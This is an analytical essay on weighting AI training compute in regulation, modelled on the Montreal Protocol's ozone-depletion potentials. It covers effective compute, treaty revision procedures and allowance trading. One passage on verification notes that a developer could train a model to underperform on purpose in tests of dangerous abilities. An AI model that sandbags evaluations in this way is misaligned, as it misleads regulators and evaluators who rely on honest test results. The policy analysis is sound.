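# Weighting AI compute by efficiency, capability or risk, on the model of ozone-depletion potentials

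## What a weighted unit does, in ozone policy and in AI

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty under which countries phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. A tonne of one chemical can do ten times the damage of a tonne of another, so the treaty sets its limits in weighted tonnes. Each country multiplies the weight of each chemical by its ozone-depletion potential (ODP), a measure of its potency, and adds up the results.

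Many government rules on artificial intelligence count the computing that goes into a model, but a given amount of computing produces a more capable model each year. One possible fix is to weight the computing, much as the ozone treaty weights its gases. The weight could reflect how efficiently a developer uses the computing, how capable the resulting model is, or how dangerous its purpose is. No treaty or law currently contains such a weighted unit, and the analogy with ozone fits only in part.

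### One total for many gases

A limit that covers many different things needs a way to add them up. Counting total tonnes would be simplest, but it would fail because a factory could cut 50 tonnes of a weak gas, make 40 more tonnes of a strong one, and report lower output while doing more damage to ozone. A separate limit for each gas would prevent that, but a country could then no longer choose to start with the gases that are cheapest for it to give up.

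The ODP gets round both troubles. It is the ozone loss caused by emitting one unit of mass of a gas, divided by the loss caused by the same mass of CFC-11, a chlorofluorocarbon that serves as the reference. CFC-11 therefore has an ODP of exactly 1.0. Annex A of the treaty, reprinted in *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Annexes* (2019), puts CFC-113 at 0.8, CFC-115 at 0.6 and halon-1301, a fire-extinguishing gas, at 10.0. Under the rule in UNEP's *Article 3*, the treaty text on the website of the United Nations Environment Programme, a country multiplies its annual production of each substance by the ODP and adds the results within each group of substances. A country that makes 100 tonnes of CFC-11 and 50 tonnes of CFC-113 gets:

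100 × 1.0 + 50 × 0.8 = 140 ODP-tonnes

Suppose the limit then falls to 100 ODP-tonnes. The country can stop making CFC-113 altogether, or it can make 40 tonnes less CFC-11. Either will do, because the two gases are fungible: they sit under one limit, and less of one makes room for more of the other. (Halons are in a different group, so a country cannot trade CFCs against them.)

The annex lists the ODPs, which are estimates open to revision and are the same for every country and factory. Nobody calculates their own weights, and a producer has to report only what it made and how much.

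### What a FLOP is, and why laws count it

A large AI model consists mainly of a huge set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts text from an enormous collection, and the computer adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. The next stage is reinforcement learning, which Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good attempts, which is how it learns to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. People then use the model, a phase engineers call inference. One answer takes very little computing, but answering hundreds of millions of users can take far more in total than training did.

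The basic unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. It is an amount of work, whereas a chip's rating in FLOP per second is a speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, an AI chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP per second, which performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP if it runs for a week. At that pace, roughly a thousand such chips would take a full year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

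The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and it then puts extra duties on the developer. In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 required reports on models above 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls training compute "by far the most common metric" for thresholds in AI policy.

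The reasons for using training compute are mostly practical. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and regulators take capability as a rough guide to risk. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and a cloud company that rents out the chips can check it afterwards from its own billing records, without learning anything about the model's design. Large runs are expensive, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that the measure is imprecise and want it used as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, with other tests used to determine what the developer must then do.

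These thresholds also differ from budgets because each applies to one model at a time. Nobody adds up the FLOP of different models or companies, as a country adds up its gases. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes something closer to the ozone sum. Each AI company would log all its computing in hours of chip time, weight the hours by make of chip to get one total, and publish how much of it goes to making models more capable. In the paper's example, that share is 66% without restraint and 20% with it. The weights correct for differences between chips but not for how good the algorithms are.

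### Why a fixed limit loosens

Advances in chemistry don't change how much ozone a tonne of CFC-11 destroys, but a FLOP of training achieves more than it used to because developers keep improving their model designs, training methods and training text. The text may matter most. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, tiny by commercial standards, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient.

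Studies cited in *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate of about 6. Suppose 6 is right and a government sets a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP. Two years later, a developer who stays at the limit can train a model that would have taken 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the law came in. To keep the limit at the original level of ability, the government would have had to cut it to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

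This has already happened to the American threshold. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote on X in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). The revoked order's general threshold would have missed those models had it stayed in force unchanged.

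Developers can also get more out of a finished model, without better pretraining, by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the illustration of an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one go, but might need only 10²⁴ in a model that uses more compute on each answer. Reinforcement learning complicates the count too. In 2024 Heim and Koessler argued for counting pretraining alone, since the later stages usually added only about 1% to the total. That argument is weaker now, because *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and computing at the time of use have both grown in importance relative to pretraining. The ozone treaty avoided this problem because everyone agrees what a tonne is, but counts of AI compute differ in what they include. The EU counts more than the main run, including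 fine-tuning and the making of synthetic training data, while many published estimates cover only the last pretraining run.

One response to the loosening is to lower the limit by hand from time to time, and another is to stop algorithms from improving. The treaty plan that Barnett discusses takes the second approach, which is drastic but avoids the need for a weight. It bans training above a fixed number of FLOP and restricts research that would make that number obsolete.

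### Three things a weight could measure

The most direct correction is for algorithmic efficiency. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the calculation with invented numbers. A company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and estimates that its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to do as well. Dividing 10²⁶ by 3 × 10²⁵ gives an efficiency multiplier of about 3, and a regulator who applied it would count the new model as 10²⁶ FLOP. This adjusted figure is called effective compute, the amount of compute that older methods would have needed to match the model's performance. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, reports proposals to define legal thresholds this way, for example as 10²⁵ FLOP "of 2023-level effective compute", and compares them to adjusting prices for inflation.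 The article adds that there is no agreed method for the calculation.

A regulator could instead weight compute by what the model can do, regardless of how the developer achieved it. Ho and colleagues combine results from 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into one score per model. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, gets 1.60, and GPT-5 gets 2.65. The scale of these scores is arbitrary, and the weights would depend on it. If the scores were used directly, an hour of chip time spent running GPT-5 would count about 1.7 times as much as an hour spent on GPT-4. The same paper has a formula that converts scores into the length of task a model can complete, and on that scale the gap is a factor of 48. Both figures come from the same benchmark results, so someone would have to decide which scale the law should use.

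Weighting by hazard starts from the purpose of the computing. The American executive order had a rough version of it. Its general reporting threshold was 10²⁶ FLOP, but for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, it was 10²³. The order contained no multiplier, but the lower threshold had the same effect as counting each FLOP of biological training a thousand times. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a blunter scheme, in effect using only weights of one and zero, for the company-wide limits that Dean and Larsen have in mind. Computing that helps to make AI more capable would count in full, and certain other work, such as narrow safety research, would not count at all.

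Any of these would come closer than raw FLOP to what regulators worry about. Heim and Koessler agree that effective compute, capability tests and direct estimates of risk are all better proxies, but they still prefer raw compute as a first filter because the alternatives are much harder to measure. The case for a weighted unit depends on whether this measurement problem can be solved.

### Four tests for a weight

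ODPs have served in a working treaty, so they give a fair idea of what a weight has to withstand. Four questions matter for the AI versions:

1. Is the weight a stable property of the thing counted?
2. Can anyone measure it closely enough?
3. Can an outsider check it?
4. Would rivals accept it?

CFC-113 is the same substance whoever makes it, so one ozone-depletion potential can apply to all of it, though scientists may revise their estimate. The efficiency multiplier of a training method may instead depend on the size of the training run. Davidson imagines a design that reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. If real methods behave like this, and he thinks many do, no annex could list a single multiplier for each method.

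How accurate a measurement must be depends on what it is used to decide. If the ozone negotiators had mistakenly set CFC-113 at 1.0, the country's total in the sum above would have been 150 ODP-tonnes instead of 140, an error of 7%. Ho and colleagues' figure of 6 for a year's progress has a range from 1 to 50. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP that uses methods one year newer than the reference, the effective compute could therefore be anywhere from 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁶. The old American threshold lies inside that range, and the European one is at its lower edge. A developer with private data on its own methods can presumably estimate the factor more precisely, which makes the question of how to check its estimate more pressing.

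An ozone inspector needs to know only which gas is in the tank and how much there is, because each gas's weight is public. With an efficiency multiplier, the company whose computing the limit restricts would hold most of the evidence, among its trade secrets. Labs rarely share such information, as Kaplan notes of the loss figures that track pretraining. Outsiders can run capability tests themselves, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* warns that a developer could train a model to do badly on purpose in tests of dangerous abilities. Companies could reframe their work to escape a hazard category, so Westover and Sheffield ask for a definition that holds up even then, and on which reasonable experts would mostly agree.

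Acceptance may be the hardest of the four. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, cites the Montreal Protocol as a precedent for his own draft AI treaty, which limits raw training compute, but he acknowledges differences. The market for CFCs was worth around $10 billion at the time of the protocol, while the chipmaker Nvidia alone had a stock market value of $4 trillion when he spoke. These figures measure different things, the size of a market and the price of a company, and Scher puts the real gap at about one and a half orders of magnitude. Not everyone agrees yet that AI is dangerous, either. A weight would also determine who gives up the most. Under an efficiency multiplier, the country with the best algorithms would get the smallest allowance of raw computing, and its rivals would have every reason to argue that its multiplier should be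 even higher.

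## How ozone-depletion potentials were calculated, written into law and revised

The negotiators of the 1987 treaty used weights calculated with computer models of the atmosphere, by a method then six years old. Scientists have recalculated the weights every few years since, but the treaty has kept nearly all of its original values, including some that now look wrong by half or more.

### How a model produces an ODP

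CFCs react with almost nothing near the ground, so they last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where the ozone layer lies. There, strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom isn't used up when it destroys an ozone molecule and can go on to destroy others, so a small amount of gas does a lot of damage.

Several research groups compared chemicals' effects on ozone in the 1970s. Donald Wuebbles, of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, introduced the idea behind the ODP in 1981, in *Relative efficiency of a number of halocarbons for destroying stratospheric ozone*. His one-dimensional computer model treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column of air. It followed each gas from the surface to the stratosphere, along with the chemical reactions on the way.

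To find the ODP of a gas, a scientist first runs the model without it and records the total amount of ozone. The scientist then adds a constant emission, say 1,000 tonnes a year, and lets the simulation continue until the gas breaks down as fast as it arrives and the ozone stops falling. This is the steady state. Another run does the same with 1,000 tonnes a year of CFC-11. Suppose (the percentages are invented) that the gas lowers total ozone by 0.008% and CFC-11 lowers it by 0.010%. The ODP is then:

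0.008 ÷ 0.010 = 0.8

OzonAction's *Ozone Depleting Potential (ODP) of Refrigerants* (2016), a fact sheet from a branch of UNEP, instead defines the potential by the total ozone loss over time from a single emission. The two definitions are equivalent because, at steady state, the air contains what is left of this year's emission and every earlier year's. The ozone loss in one year therefore equals the total loss that one year's emission causes over its lifetime.

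Dividing by the result for CFC-11 also makes the potential less sensitive to errors in the model. If a reaction rate is slightly wrong, the error affects both runs in much the same way and mostly drops out of the ratio. Models in the late 1980s could therefore rank the gases even though they still lacked the reactions on cloud particles that produce the ozone hole over Antarctica, and so predicted ozone loss there poorly.

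The method implicitly gives ozone lost 300 years from now the same weight as ozone lost next year. This matters for a gas like CFC-115, which has an atmospheric lifetime of 540 years according to *Summary of Abundances, Lifetimes, ODPs, REs, GWPs, and GTPs* (Burkholder and Hodnebrog, 2022), part of an assessment for the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and UNEP. Less than a fifth of the CFC-115 emitted today will have broken down after a century. Climate policy's equivalent of the ODP, the global warming potential (GWP), requires an explicit choice of period because it compares a gas with carbon dioxide over a stated number of years. For HCFC-22, a refrigerant that replaced some CFCs, the same source gives a GWP of 5,610 over 20 years and 546 over 500 years.

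By 1989 the modelling had become a joint exercise between industry and outside scientists. Fisher, Hales and their colleagues, who wrote *Relative Effects on Stratospheric Ozone of Halogenated Methanes and Ethanes*, worked at Du Pont (the largest maker of CFCs), a private research firm, Livermore and the University of Oslo. Livermore had also built a two-dimensional model, which added latitude. In some cases its relative efficiencies were larger near the poles than in the tropics, and the older one-dimensional model overstated the global average. *Aspects of CFC relative ozone destruction efficiencies* reports these results and recommends that decisions on CFC production take them into account.

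### A shortcut from measurements

Running a full model for every gas is slow, and Burkholder and Hodnebrog's table has 274 HCFCs alone. Scientists can instead use a "semi-empirical" formula, which relies more on measured quantities. For a gas that contains chlorine:

ODP = (chlorine atoms ÷ 3) × (release factor ÷ release factor of CFC-11) × (lifetime ÷ lifetime of CFC-11) × (molecular mass of CFC-11 ÷ molecular mass)

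The 3 is the number of chlorine atoms in a molecule of CFC-11. The release factor is the share of the gas that has released its chlorine after the air has spent a few years in the stratosphere, and scientists can estimate it from air samples. The last term converts a comparison per molecule into one per tonne, since a tonne of a lighter gas contains more molecules.

HCFC-22 has one chlorine atom, a lifetime of 11.6 years against 52 for CFC-11, and a molecular mass of 86.5 against 137.4. Leaving out the release factor gives:

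1/3 × 11.6/52 × 137.4/86.5 = 0.12

The published ODP is 0.038, which implies a release factor about a third of CFC-11's. CFC-115 also has one chlorine atom, but its very long lifetime raises the same product to about 3.1. Its ODP is only 0.45 because it is so stable that, even in the stratosphere, it releases roughly a seventh as much chlorine as CFC-11 does.

The formula includes an extra factor of 60 for gases that contain bromine, because a bromine atom destroys about 60 times as much ozone as a chlorine atom. This is why halon-1301 can have an ODP above 10 with only one bromine atom.

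Semi-empirical estimates sometimes differed from the models' results. In an early comparison, the semi-empirical figure for HCFC-22 was 20 to 80% above the models' range. For some halons over the poles, the semi-empirical figure was as much as twice some of the model estimates.

Every ODP also depends on the lifetime of the reference gas, CFC-11, which is in the denominator of the formula. The accepted lifetime was 45 years in 2006 and is now 52, and this change alone lowers the ODP of every other gas by 13%. In effective compute, a reference recipe plays the role of CFC-11, so an error in measuring it would likewise affect every multiplier.

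### Putting estimates into a treaty

Article 3 of the treaty uses the weights to calculate each country's production and consumption in ODP-tonnes. Consumption is production plus imports minus exports, so a country that makes 140 ODP-tonnes, imports 30 and exports 50 consumes 120. Governments report plain metric tonnes each year and the treaty's secretariat converts them to ODP-tonnes, as OzonAction explains.

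An ODP describes the damage from a tonne emitted, but the treaty applies it to tonnes made and traded, which are much easier to count. A country can subtract from its total any gas that it destroys with an approved technology. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties approved a new one, steam plasma arc, in November 2026. A country can also subtract feedstock, which is gas that a factory uses up in making other chemicals. The feedstock exemption was based on the assumption that only 0.5% of this gas would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, trace part of the delay in the ozone layer's recovery to this exemption. Better ODPs would not have helped, because an ODP is applied only to the tonnes that the rules count.

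The drafters knew the weights were provisional. A note under Annex A of *The Montreal Protocol* describes them as "estimates based on existing knowledge" that will be reviewed and revised periodically. The 1987 text listed the weight for halon-2402 as "to be determined", and the parties settled on 6.0 two years later.

Annex C, which covers HCFCs, gives a range of values for gases whose potency is less certain, and the highest value in the range applies. The ranges arise because one name can cover several isomers, which are molecules with the same atoms in different arrangements. HCFC-123 has three isomers, and the annex gives it a range of 0.02 to 0.06, with a separate value of 0.02 for the isomer that companies sell. Burkholder and Hodnebrog now put the three at 0.02, 0.039 and 0.124, so even the top of the treaty's range was too low for the most potent isomer.

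A rule like this makes little difference when the ranges are narrow and the important gases have their own values. Its effect on AI would be drastic. At the top of Ho and colleagues' range, a training run that used methods one year newer than the reference would count as fifty times its actual compute.

Under Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol*, the parties may adjust the ODPs in Annexes A, B, C and E on the basis of scientific assessments, which expert panels carry out at least every four years under Article 6. The parties try for consensus first. If that fails, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The adjustment binds every party, even those that voted against it, and takes effect without ratification six months after the official notification. Adding a new gas to the treaty requires an amendment,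 which binds only the countries that ratify it.

The procedure is quick by the standards of international law. The parties agreed on the first large set of changes, the *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), in London on 29 June 1990, and the changes were in force by 7 March 1991.

The *Kigali Amendment* (2024), adopted in 2016 and published in Britain's treaty series in 2024, extended the arrangement to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which warm the climate but don't deplete ozone. The treaty weights HFCs by global warming potential (GWP), and the amendment lets the parties adjust GWPs in the same way as ODPs. Like the ODPs, the treaty's GWPs have started to go out of date. Annex A lists a 100-year GWP of 4,750 for CFC-11, while the 2022 assessment gives 6,410.

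### The gap between the treaty and the science

The table compares some of the treaty's weights with scientific estimates. The 2010 and 2014 estimates come from OzonAction's fact sheet, and the 2022 estimates come from Burkholder and Hodnebrog.

| Gas | ODP in the treaty | Scientific estimate | Year of WMO assessment | Treaty value ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halon-1301 | 10.0 | 15.2 | 2014 | 0.7 |
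| Carbon tetrachloride | 1.1 | 0.72 | 2014 | 1.5 |
| Methyl bromide | 0.6 | 0.66 | 2010 | 0.9 |
| HCFC-22 | 0.055 | 0.038 | 2022 | 1.4 |
| CFC-115 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 2022 | 1.3 |
| CFC-13 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 2022 | 3.3 |

Most of the errors are within a factor of about 1.5, in both directions. CFC-13 has a much larger error, but it was never a major product. CFC-12, one of the most widely used gases, has a weight of 1.0 in the treaty and 0.75 in the 2022 assessment.

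The parties could have corrected all of this under Article 2(9). They have used the article many times, but almost always to lower limits or bring dates forward. The London adjustments of 1990 dealt with production and consumption, as did the Copenhagen adjustments of 1992, which became binding on all parties on 22 September 1993, according to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. In 1995 the *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* tightened the HCFC limit by changing "three point one" to "two point eight" in its formula. In 1997 the *Adjustments agreed at the Ninth Meeting of the Parties* dealt with the production of Annex B substances.

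Methyl bromide, a pesticide, seems to be the exception. The parties gave it an ODP of 0.7 when they added it to the treaty in 1992, and the annex now lists 0.6. The treaty value still did not track the research. The WMO assessment of 1998 put the ODP at 0.37 (after first misprinting it as 0.57), and by 2010 the estimate was back up to 0.66.

Little is on record about why the parties left the other values unchanged. The closest thing to an official reason is OzonAction's point that fixed "reporting values" provide standardisation. A single gas can have half a dozen published ODPs, and two governments that used different ones could not compare their totals.

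Several other reasons are easy to infer. One is that many of the errors had no effect on what countries had to do. Carbon tetrachloride is the only gas in its group, and its limit is a percentage of each country's own past level. A country that made 1,000 tonnes in the base year and has to cut by 85% would have a limit of 165 ODP-tonnes with an ODP of 1.1, or 108 with an ODP of 0.72, but both equal 150 actual tonnes. The weight matters only where different gases share a limit, as the three halons do.

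Scientific estimates of ozone-depletion potentials also rose and fell. The treaty gives CFC-113 a value of 0.8. Successive WMO assessments put it at 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 0.85 and 0.81, and the latest puts it at 0.82. If the parties had followed every revision, they would have raised the weight by a quarter and then returned it almost to where it began, and chemical companies would have had to adjust their plans each time. The contracts that fund the HCFC phase-out in developing countries would also have needed review, because they state consumption limits in ODP-tonnes.

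Finally, the treaty's limits were due to fall to zero. A wrong weight can distort the order in which a country gives up its gases, but it makes no difference once the limit reaches zero. The Ozone Secretariat says the parties have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, and the main outcomes it lists from their November 2026 meeting concern funding, emissions and monitoring. Most AI proposals aim to cap or slow computing while allowing plenty of it to continue, so a wrong weight would keep distorting the total for as long as the cap lasted.

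### Gases with no fixed potency

Ozone-depletion potentials work because a CFC lasts for decades. Winds spread it around the planet long before it breaks down, so a tonne does the same harm wherever it is released. Some other gases, called very short-lived substances, break down within days or months. Burkholder and Hodnebrog set the cutoff at a lifetime of about half a year.

The harm these gases do to the ozone layer depends on how much of them survives the trip to the stratosphere. If a gas has a lifetime of 20 days, about 61% of it arrives when a tropical storm system carries it up in 10 days, but less than 1% arrives when it leaves a factory in northern Europe and takes 100 days. A tonne released in the tropics would then do about 90 times as much harm as a tonne released in northern Europe. These journey times are invented, but strong upward air currents are more common in the tropics.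 More than 99% of CFC-11 would survive either journey.

The lifetime also varies, because sunlight and the chemicals that break a gas down differ by place and season. For example, propane, which has an ODP of zero, is usually given a lifetime of 15 days, but local values range from about 10 to 27 days. Burkholder and Hodnebrog still give one ODP for each short-lived gas, but describe these as representative values that probably do not hold for every place and time of emission.

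A second problem is that the standard ODP counts ozone loss at every height, including near the ground, where ozone is a pollutant and losing some isn't harmful. Decades after devising the measure, Wuebbles, with Jun Zhang and others, proposed a version that counts only ozone loss in the stratosphere. According to an industry summary of their paper, *The Ozone Depletion Potential Definition and Very Short-Lived Substances (CF3I and HCFOs)*, the two versions agree for long-lived gases but can differ widely for very short-lived ones. For one new refrigerant and foam-blowing agent, HCFO-1233zd(E), about 53% of the ozone loss takes place below the stratosphere. The industry has an interest in low ODPs for its new products, though this one's effect on ozone is tiny by either measure.

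A regulator could set a separate weight for such gases in each region and season, but then an inspector would have to know where and when every tonne escaped. The treaty mostly avoids the problem by leaving very short-lived substances uncontrolled. The scale-dependent training methods that Davidson describes would pose the same problem for AI, because their potency depends on how a developer uses them.

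### Why countries accepted the weights

ODPs were based on public chemistry. Anyone can look up HCFC-22's molecular mass and the number of chlorine atoms it contains, and any well-equipped laboratory can measure how fast it reacts. Manufacturers had no private knowledge they could use to bias the result, and Du Pont's scientists published their calculations alongside those of academics. Each gas had the same ODP whoever made it, so no firm could argue that its own CFC-12 was less harmful to ozone than a competitor's.

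Countries also had a source of scientific advice they were prepared to rely on. The treaty's Scientific Assessment Panel currently has co-chairs from Britain, Rwanda and two American agencies, and hundreds of experts write and review its reports, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, a page from NOAA, the US oceanic and atmospheric agency. The reports come out every four years as direct input to the treaty, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). For the 2026 edition, NOAA lists two rounds of drafts, an external review in April, a 1 June deadline for journals to accept every paper it cites, and a week-long review meeting in Geneva in July. The full report is due at the end of December.

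The panel's findings are probably easier to accept because it only advises the parties, who make the decisions. A government can agree that halon-1301 is worse than the annex implies without taking on any new obligation. The parties also consult the panel on findings that are awkward for some of them. Atmospheric measurements show more HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, than countries' reports account for, and at the November 2026 meeting the parties asked the panel for further analysis.

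Governments could set up a similar panel for AI within a few years, but it could hardly insist on published papers while companies keep their best training methods secret.

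## What could be exchanged for what: ozone groups and baskets of AI compute

The drafters of the Montreal Protocol sorted the gases into groups, each with its own limit, although ODPs would have allowed a single limit covering all the gases. A country could trade one gas against another only within a group. An AI agreement would also have to decide which kinds of computing count towards the same total. That decision is harder because the amount of training that a given amount of running time can replace varies by task and model.

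### Why halons had their own limit

The 1987 treaty covered five CFCs in one group and three halons in another. UNEP's *Article 2*, the original text of the limits, required each country to freeze its CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut them to 80% of that level from mid-1993 and to 50% from mid-1998. Halons only had to stay at or below their 1986 level, starting in about 1992.

The split was probably due to the use of halons in firefighting. Robert Reinstein, who negotiated this article for the United States, recalls in an interview for ADST, an American archive of diplomats' oral histories, that halons protected aircraft cockpits and that both superpowers wanted to keep them for military use. There was "a big push" to include halons because they were so potent, but how fast countries could give them up depended on finding alternatives. Leaving them out would also have been risky. The US Environmental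 Protection Agency (EPA 1987) noted that the air still contained very small amounts of halons compared with CFCs, but limited measurements suggested that one halon was increasing by 23% a year.

Suppose a country makes 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 (ODP 1) and 20 tonnes of halon-1301 (ODP 10), or 1,200 ODP-tonnes in total. Under a shared limit, a 50% cut would leave 600 ODP-tonnes. The country could keep all its halon and cut CFC-11 to 400 tonnes, or give up halon and make 600 tonnes of CFC-11. Refrigerator makers would in effect be competing with fire crews for the same allowance. Under separate limits like those of 1987, the country would make 500 tonnes of CFC-11 and keep its 20 tonnes of halon. The total would be higher, at 700 ODP-tonnes, but neither industry could take the other's share.

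The two groups also had separate timetables, which the parties later used to phase out halons sooner. According to UNEP's *Annex A*, developed countries had to end halon production by 1 January 1994, two years before CFC production, except for uses the parties agreed were essential.

Separate groups also limit the damage from a wrong weight. The 2014 scientific estimate for halon-1301 was 15.2, about 50% above the treaty's value of 10. In a combined group, a country that gave up one tonne of halon-1301 could have made only 10 extra tonnes of CFC-11, when the science would have justified 15. With separate groups, the error could not affect CFCs. The five CFCs have treaty weights between 0.6 and 1.0, so the totals within their group never depended on comparing very different substances.

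Within the group, producers could choose which chemicals to cut. CFC-113 was mainly a solvent for cleaning electronics, CFC-12 a refrigerant and CFC-11 a foam-blowing agent. If a substitute for the solvent arrived before one for the refrigerant, a country could cut CFC-113 and keep supplying its refrigerators with CFC-12 for longer.

### Moving allowances between countries and companies

The treaty also lets countries transfer production limits to each other. This mattered to industry because, according to Reinstein, chemical plants don't run well below about 70% of capacity. Suppose two countries each have a plant that makes 90 tonnes a year at 90% of capacity, and each country's limit falls to 45 tonnes. Both plants would have to run at 45% of capacity. If one country closes its plant and transfers its 45 tonnes to the other, the remaining plant can keep making 90 tonnes without raising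 the two countries' combined production above their combined limit.

At first, only countries that made less than 25,000 ODP-tonnes of CFCs in 1986 could start such a transfer of production. Article 2(5) of the amended *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer (1987)* lets any party do so, for most groups of gases. The countries involved must notify the treaty's secretariat and keep their combined production within the limits for that group. Reinstein objects to calling this emissions trading and prefers "capacity rationalization".

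Transfers between countries under the ozone treaty don't change the harm to ozone, but a transfer of AI compute could lead to a more capable model if the receiving country has better algorithms, even though the number of FLOP stays the same.

The United States went further and let companies trade quotas. In 1987, EPA proposed giving the quotas to the firms that had made or imported the gases in 1986. It worried that scarcity would push up prices and give those firms excessive profits, so it also asked for comments on charging a fee or auctioning the quotas.

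Congress later passed a law, *42 USC 7671f*, that lets a company exchange an allowance for one substance for an allowance for another "on an ozone depletion weighted basis". For the more potent gases, including CFCs and halons, both substances must be in the same group. The exchange must also leave total production lower than it would otherwise have been.

EPA's *Flexibility in the HCFC Allowance System* (2015) works through an example with two HCFCs, the weaker gases that replaced many CFCs. A company has allowances for 10,000 kg of HCFC-142b (ODP 0.065) and wants to make HCFC-22 (ODP 0.055):

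10,000 × 0.065 ÷ 0.055 = 11,818 kg

EPA then deducts 0.1%, which leaves 11,806 kg. The deduction was 1% for the more potent gases. EPA put all HCFCs in one pool to make trading as flexible as possible. It promised to process each request within three working days, which a fixed, public list of weights makes possible.

Trading makes errors in the weights matter more, though. In another of EPA's examples, a company gives up 275,000 kg of HCFC-123 so that another can make 100,000 kg of HCFC-22. Both amounts equal 5,500 ODP-kilograms at the official weights. With Burkholder and Hodnebrog's ODP of 0.038 for HCFC-22, the second amount is only 3,800, so the trade does less harm than the official weights imply. A trade in the opposite direction would raise the true damage by 45% without changing the official total. Companies choose trades for profit, so they may choose the more harmful direction.

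### A one-way bridge between groups

HCFCs were needed as substitutes for CFCs, but a country that had hardly used HCFCs in 1989 would have had almost no room to switch if its limit had been its past HCFC use. The parties therefore agreed, in UNEP's *Article 2F*, that a developed country's HCFC limit from 1996 would be its 1989 HCFC consumption plus 2.8% of its 1989 CFC consumption, both in ODP-tonnes.

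Take a country that consumed 200 ODP-tonnes of HCFCs and 10,000 of CFCs in 1989 (again, invented figures). Its limit is:

200 + 0.028 × 10,000 = 480 ODP-tonnes

HCFC-22 has an ODP of only 0.055, so the extra 280 ODP-weighted tonnes are enough for about 5,100 actual tonnes of it. The limit then fell to 65% of the starting level in 2004, 25% in 2010 and 10% in 2015. Since 2020 only 0.5% has been allowed, for a few uses such as servicing old equipment, and this allowance ends in 2030.

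The parties applied the 2.8% once, to a year that was already over, so countries could not game it or keep using it as an exchange rate. A country that cut its CFCs faster than required got no additional HCFCs, and one that used fewer HCFCs could not make more CFCs. The parties took the same approach in 2016 for HFCs, the next generation of substitutes. The standard limit for developed countries starts from average HFC consumption in 2011–2013 plus 15% of the HCFC starting level, with both converted to carbon dioxide equivalents.

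### What an AI basket might hold

For AI, a basket would be the set of computing activities that share one limit. The obvious candidates are pretraining, reinforcement learning, research experiments and running finished models. The last includes both answering customers and internal work, where models now write code and help run experiments.

Categories of AI compute, such as training and inference, are much harder to keep apart than CFCs and halons. Reinforcement learning includes running the model on practice tasks, so a single job can belong to two categories at once. Conversations with customers can become training data, so a job can change category months after it has finished.

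Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that if limits only delay training runs while experiments continue, better methods pile up unused, which he calls a "software overhang". Capability could then jump when a government next approves a large run, and another country could steal the methods in the meantime. If he is right, experiments and training should be in the same basket, under one limit.

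### How far running a model can replace training it

If longer reasoning or repeated attempts replaced training at a known and stable rate, a regulator could use that rate as a weight, as EPA used 0.065 and 0.055.

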